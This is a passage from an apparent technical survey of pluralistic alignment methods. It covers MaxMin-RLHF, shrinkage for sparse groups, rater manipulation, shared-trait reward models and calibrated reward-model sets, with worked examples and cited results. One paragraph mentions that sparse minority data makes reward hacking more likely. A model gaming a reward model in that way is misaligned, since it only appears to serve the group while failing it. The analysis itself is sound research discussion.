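$$\min_u E[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

When nobody knows who belongs to which group, the algorithm works the groups out from the ratings.

1. Start with a fixed number of reward models, one for each group.
2. Assign each rater to the model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices.
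3. Retrain each model on its own raters' choices, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. Find the group with the lowest average reward under the current language model, and use PPO to raise that reward. Repeat, because another group may now be lowest.

A single reward model can't do this because it learns an average of the groups' preferences. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the ratings comes from group $u$ and the rest from group $v$, and let $p$ be the pooled chance of choosing one response over another. Then

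$$p - p_u = (1-\eta)(p_v - p_u)$$

If 80% of ratings come from people who choose formal answers 90% of the time, and 20% from people who choose them 10% of the time, the pooled chance of choosing a formal answer is 74%. That is 16 percentage points from the large group's rate and 64 from the small group's. Chakraborty and colleagues derive from this effect a lower bound on a group's loss. The bound grows as the group's share of the ratings shrinks and its preferences become more distinctive.

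The bound that the MaxMin-RLHF paper calls an impossibility result measures a group's loss relative to a language model trained for that group alone. When two groups want opposite things, any single model, including one trained with MaxMin-RLHF, falls short of that standard for at least one of them.

### Tests with simulated raters

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

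The larger tests used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When two groups had equally many raters, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the figures were 71.6% and 42.0%, so the model did worse than chance for the minority. On test data with the same ten-to-one mix, its overall accuracy would be about 69%, as good as with equal groups, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss the problem.

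The next table shows how often GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers above the starting model's, judging by the first group's preferences and then by the second's. The second group is the minority in the last column.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, equal groups | One reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
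| 3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned its rewards from equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. The second group gained 2 to 8 points there, which is too little to establish with 50 test prompts. The tests also don't cover learning a minority's reward from few ratings, which is the hard part.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the worst-group idea to training without a separate reward model.

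### Two kinds of minimum

Taking the lowest score over groups of raters looks just like taking the lowest score over an ensemble, but the first uses maximin as a standard of fairness and the second uses it as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted that these are "two very different things".

In the earlier ensemble example, eight members scored a response +1 and two scored it −1. Because they were all estimating the same quantity, at least some were wrong, and taking the minimum guards against such errors until more ratings bring the scores into agreement. But if 80% of people value the response at +1 and 20% at −1, both scores can be right, and more ratings won't remove the difference. Taking the minimum over the two groups then protects the 20%, but an ensemble trained on pooled ratings can't, because with enough data its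 members all score the majority's favorite highest.

### When the small group has few ratings

Let X be that divisive response, and let Y be a response that both groups value at 0.2. The pooled mean is 0.6 for X and 0.2 for Y, so ordinary RLHF ranks X higher, while max-min ranks Y higher because one group values X at −1.

Now suppose the small group has rated each response only four times, and single ratings have a standard deviation of 1. Groups usually agree, so their true scores typically differ from the pooled mean by only 0.25. Shrinkage then gives the small group's own average a weight of one fifth:

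$$\frac{0.25^2}{0.25^2 + 1/4} = 0.2, \qquad 0.2\,(-1) + 0.8\,(0.6) = 0.28$$

The large group has hundreds of ratings, so its scores hardly change. The table shows the small group's score for each response, because that score decides the outcome. The margin is two standard errors.

| Estimate for the small group | X | Y | Max-min picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own average | −1 | 0.2 | Y |
| Shrunk toward the pooled mean | 0.28 | 0.2 | X |
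| Its own average minus a margin | −2 | −0.8 | Y |
| Shrunk, then minus a margin | −0.17 | −0.25 | X |

Shrinkage does the most harm on the few responses where the group really differs from the rest, which are the ones max-min is meant to handle. The pooled mean mostly reflects the majority's opinion. Y wins again once the small group's own average has a weight of at least one quarter, which takes six ratings. PEBS, which applies shrinkage to individual raters, moves estimates in the same way but can't change which answer wins.

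Using a lower bound avoids this problem, but it can reject a better answer because the small group has rated it too few times. In the table, the small group rated X and Y equally often, so the margins cancel. Suppose instead that a familiar answer is worth 0.2 to everyone and the small group has rated it 100 times, which puts its lower bound at about 0. A new answer is worth 0.8 to everyone, but the small group has rated it only four times. Its margin is 1, so those four ratings must average more than 1 for it to be chosen, which happens 34% of the time. The other 66% of the time, the new answer is rejected even though both groups would prefer it. With 25 ratings from the small group, it is rejected only 2% of the time.

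Even without a margin, noise in the four ratings would block the new answer 12% of the time. With ten such groups, this would happen about 70% of the time, because one group with low ratings by chance is enough to block it. This is the optimizer's curse in reverse, since taking the minimum selects the estimates that are too low. Dividing raters into finer groups therefore makes every new answer look worse for at least one group.

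Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, analyze a rule of this kind, which takes the worst plausible value for each group and then the lowest of those values. Their bound on the loss depends on the worst coverage of the best policy in any group's comparisons and on the smallest number of comparisons any group supplied, so poor data from one group weakens the whole guarantee.

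Sparse data also make reward hacking more likely. Each step of MaxMin-RLHF raises the lowest reward, so if a minority is worst off, training mostly raises the score from the reward model fitted to the fewest ratings. If that model overrates an answer, the group can appear well served when it isn't.

### Learning shared traits from everyone

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) measured how MaxMin-RLHF performs as the minority's share of the data shrinks. In their movie-review test, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser extent, short. A policy trained on the true rewards gave the minority a score of 0.808. With MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's score was 0.673 when the minority supplied 20% of the data and 0.590 when it supplied 1%.

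Their remedy writes each group's reward weights as

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

The algorithm learns the matrix $B$, which describes a few traits such as brevity, from everybody's ratings. The short list $w_u$ records how much group $u$ cares about each trait. The algorithm can therefore use the majority's ratings to learn what brevity is without assuming that the minority values it equally. The minority's score rose to 0.725 with 20% of the data and 0.687 with 1%.

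The results were mixed for math explanations, where the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted step-by-step questions. When the minority supplied 5% of the data, shared traits raised its score from 0.137 to 0.288, but when it supplied 20%, they lowered its score from 0.296 to 0.270. A group with enough ratings of its own may do better when its taste doesn't have to fit shared traits.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz also subtract a margin for uncertainty. It is the same for every group, however few ratings the group has, so it can't produce the veto described above. But it must be too small for a group with hardly any ratings, because $w_u$ can come only from that group's own choices. The analysis by Zhong and colleagues keeps this cost. With $M$ groups, $n$ comparisons from each, $d$ features and $r$ shared traits, their squared error is, up to constants and a small extra term,

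$$\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}\right)$$

The first part is the error from learning a group's own weights, which data from other groups can't reduce. The second is the error from learning the traits, which the groups share. Without sharing, the error is about $d/n$, so the formula implies an improvement only if $M$ exceeds $r^2\log d$. With 2,000 features and three traits, that threshold is about 68 groups.

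Sharing information across groups can help with fewer comparisons than the formula guarantees. In a simulation by Zhong and colleagues with 24 groups in three clusters, sharing beat estimating each group separately at every sample size tested. A pooled reward model still had a large loss no matter how many comparisons it was trained on, even when every group counted equally, because pooling discarded who had made each choice.

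### Misplaced, careless and dishonest raters

Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm put every simulated rater in the right group after four rounds, but real raters make few comparisons and are harder to place. Suppose 100 raters are split into a group of 80 and a group of 20, only two of each rater's comparisons concern the issue that divides the groups, and raters choose their own group's side 80% of the time. An algorithm that breaks ties at random will misplace one rater in five. The inferred small group will contain 16 of its 20 true members and 16 raters from the large group, so its score for X will be about 0 instead of −1.

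Careless raters can do more damage. Suppose every group's reward is measured so that the reference model scores 0. People who click at random have a reward of 0 for every response, so under any trained model, their group's total is minus the KL penalty. That total is highest when the model doesn't change. If the algorithm puts these people in their own group, max-min will therefore leave the language model unchanged. Removing them first is risky because Fleisig and colleagues found that filters for careless raters often remove honest dissenters.

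Raters can also change the outcome by exaggerating their preferences. Suppose the small group values X at 0.3 and Y at 0.4, while the large group values X at 1 and Y at 0.2. Max-min picks X because its lowest value is 0.3, compared with 0.2 for Y. If the small group's members choose Y over X 80% of the time, instead of the 52% that their true values imply, X appears to be worth −1 to them and max-min picks Y. Each member of the small group gains 0.1, and each member of the large group loses 0.8.

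Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that raters can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF. They also prove that with $k$ raters, any method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare. Their compromise estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature and then applies pessimism. Under an assumption about which policies are possible, the gain from lying shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons. But if 80 raters give a feature positive weight and 20 give it negative weight, the median is positive, so this defense against manipulation gives up the protection of minorities.

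Some honest preferences may not deserve protection either. *Position* (2026) argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws. It puts a non-negotiable floor first and acknowledges that this would rule out many actual preferences. Max-min has no such floor, so if a group enjoys abuse of others, its low score for polite answers counts like any other.

### What the majority pays

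In the example with X and Y, choosing Y makes each member of the large group lose 0.8 and each member of the small group gain 1.2. Among 100 people, the losses total 64 and the gains total 24. If the small group were only 1% of people, the losses would total about 79 and the gains 1.2, but max-min would still choose Y because it doesn't depend on group size.

The winner can also depend on an arbitrary zero point. If we add 2 to all the small group's rewards, they fit the group's choices equally well, but X's lowest score is now 1 and Y's is 0.2, so X wins. Measuring every group's reward relative to the reference model fixes the zero point, but someone has to decide that the reference model is a fair baseline. Zhong and colleagues fix the zero point in advance and acknowledge that a different one may lead to a different policy.

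Some rules are less extreme. Zhong and colleagues mainly study Nash welfare, which maximizes the product of the groups' values and so gives extra weight to low ones without ignoring the rest. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyzes alignment with a limit on harm, among other options. If no group's average may fall below −0.4, for example, the system could give X and Y equally often, which would give the large group an average of 0.6 and the small group −0.4.

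Pooling all the ratings also weighs people against each other, though developers may not think of it that way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that MaxMin-RLHF and competing methods make the weighing rule more explicit, but that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

### Reward models that vote like the raters

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do without groups. They point out that people who share every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that one person's preferences vary with context. Their method trains a small set of reward models, each with a weight, and lets them vote. For a pair of responses, let $\hat p$ be the total weight of the models that score the first one higher, and $p^*$ the share of people who prefer it. The set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if,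 on average over pairs,

$$E\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

If 80% of people prefer X to Y, four of five equally weighted models should too.

A set of $1/(4\varepsilon)$ models, rounded up, is always enough to keep the error within $\varepsilon$. If we pick $k$ people at random and give each a model that matches their preferences, the share of these models that score the first response higher has variance $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Some choice of $k$ people must do at least as well as the average, so a set with that error exists. A typical gap of 10 percentage points corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and needs at most 25 models. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares, so Halpern and colleagues add models one at a time, training each to correct the remaining error.

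Having only $n$ raters per pair adds the same amount, $E[p^*(1-p^*)/n]$, to the expected error of every set of models, so it doesn't change which set is best. In principle, the method can therefore work with even one rater per pair if there are many pairs.

Halpern and colleagues tested sets of up to eight models on four datasets that averaged 3.5 to 10 ratings per pair. One dataset used scores from models in place of human ratings. Sets of two to four models often predicted the votes better than the best possible single model, but that single model could only predict a unanimous vote for one side. On an 80–20 split its squared error is at least 0.04, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that predicts 80% has no error. The advantage of a set over an ordinary reward model is instead that its members can each rank a different answer first. The trained models did rank new answers differently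 from one another, though the researchers didn't use them to train language models.

A minority's gain depends on how developers use the set. The table shows the average value to each group in the original example, assuming four fifths of the models favor X and the rest favor Y.

| Rule | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean | 1 | −1 |
| Max-min | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Calibrated set, model drawn at random | 0.84 | −0.76 |
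| Calibrated set, user picks the model | 1 | 0.2 |

With random draws, members of the small group still get X 80% of the time. Letting users pick a model serves both groups, as long as a model for the small group exists. Calibration doesn't ensure that one does. Leaving out a view held by 1% of people adds only 0.0001 to the squared error on the pairs where they differ from everyone else, so a small set of models will probably omit it.

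Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove models that disagree unusually often with the population, with a limited loss of calibration. This is meant to keep out extreme views, but like other tests based on agreement, it could also remove the model of a 20% minority that opposed the majority on every pair, whether the minority's views were malicious or merely uncommon.
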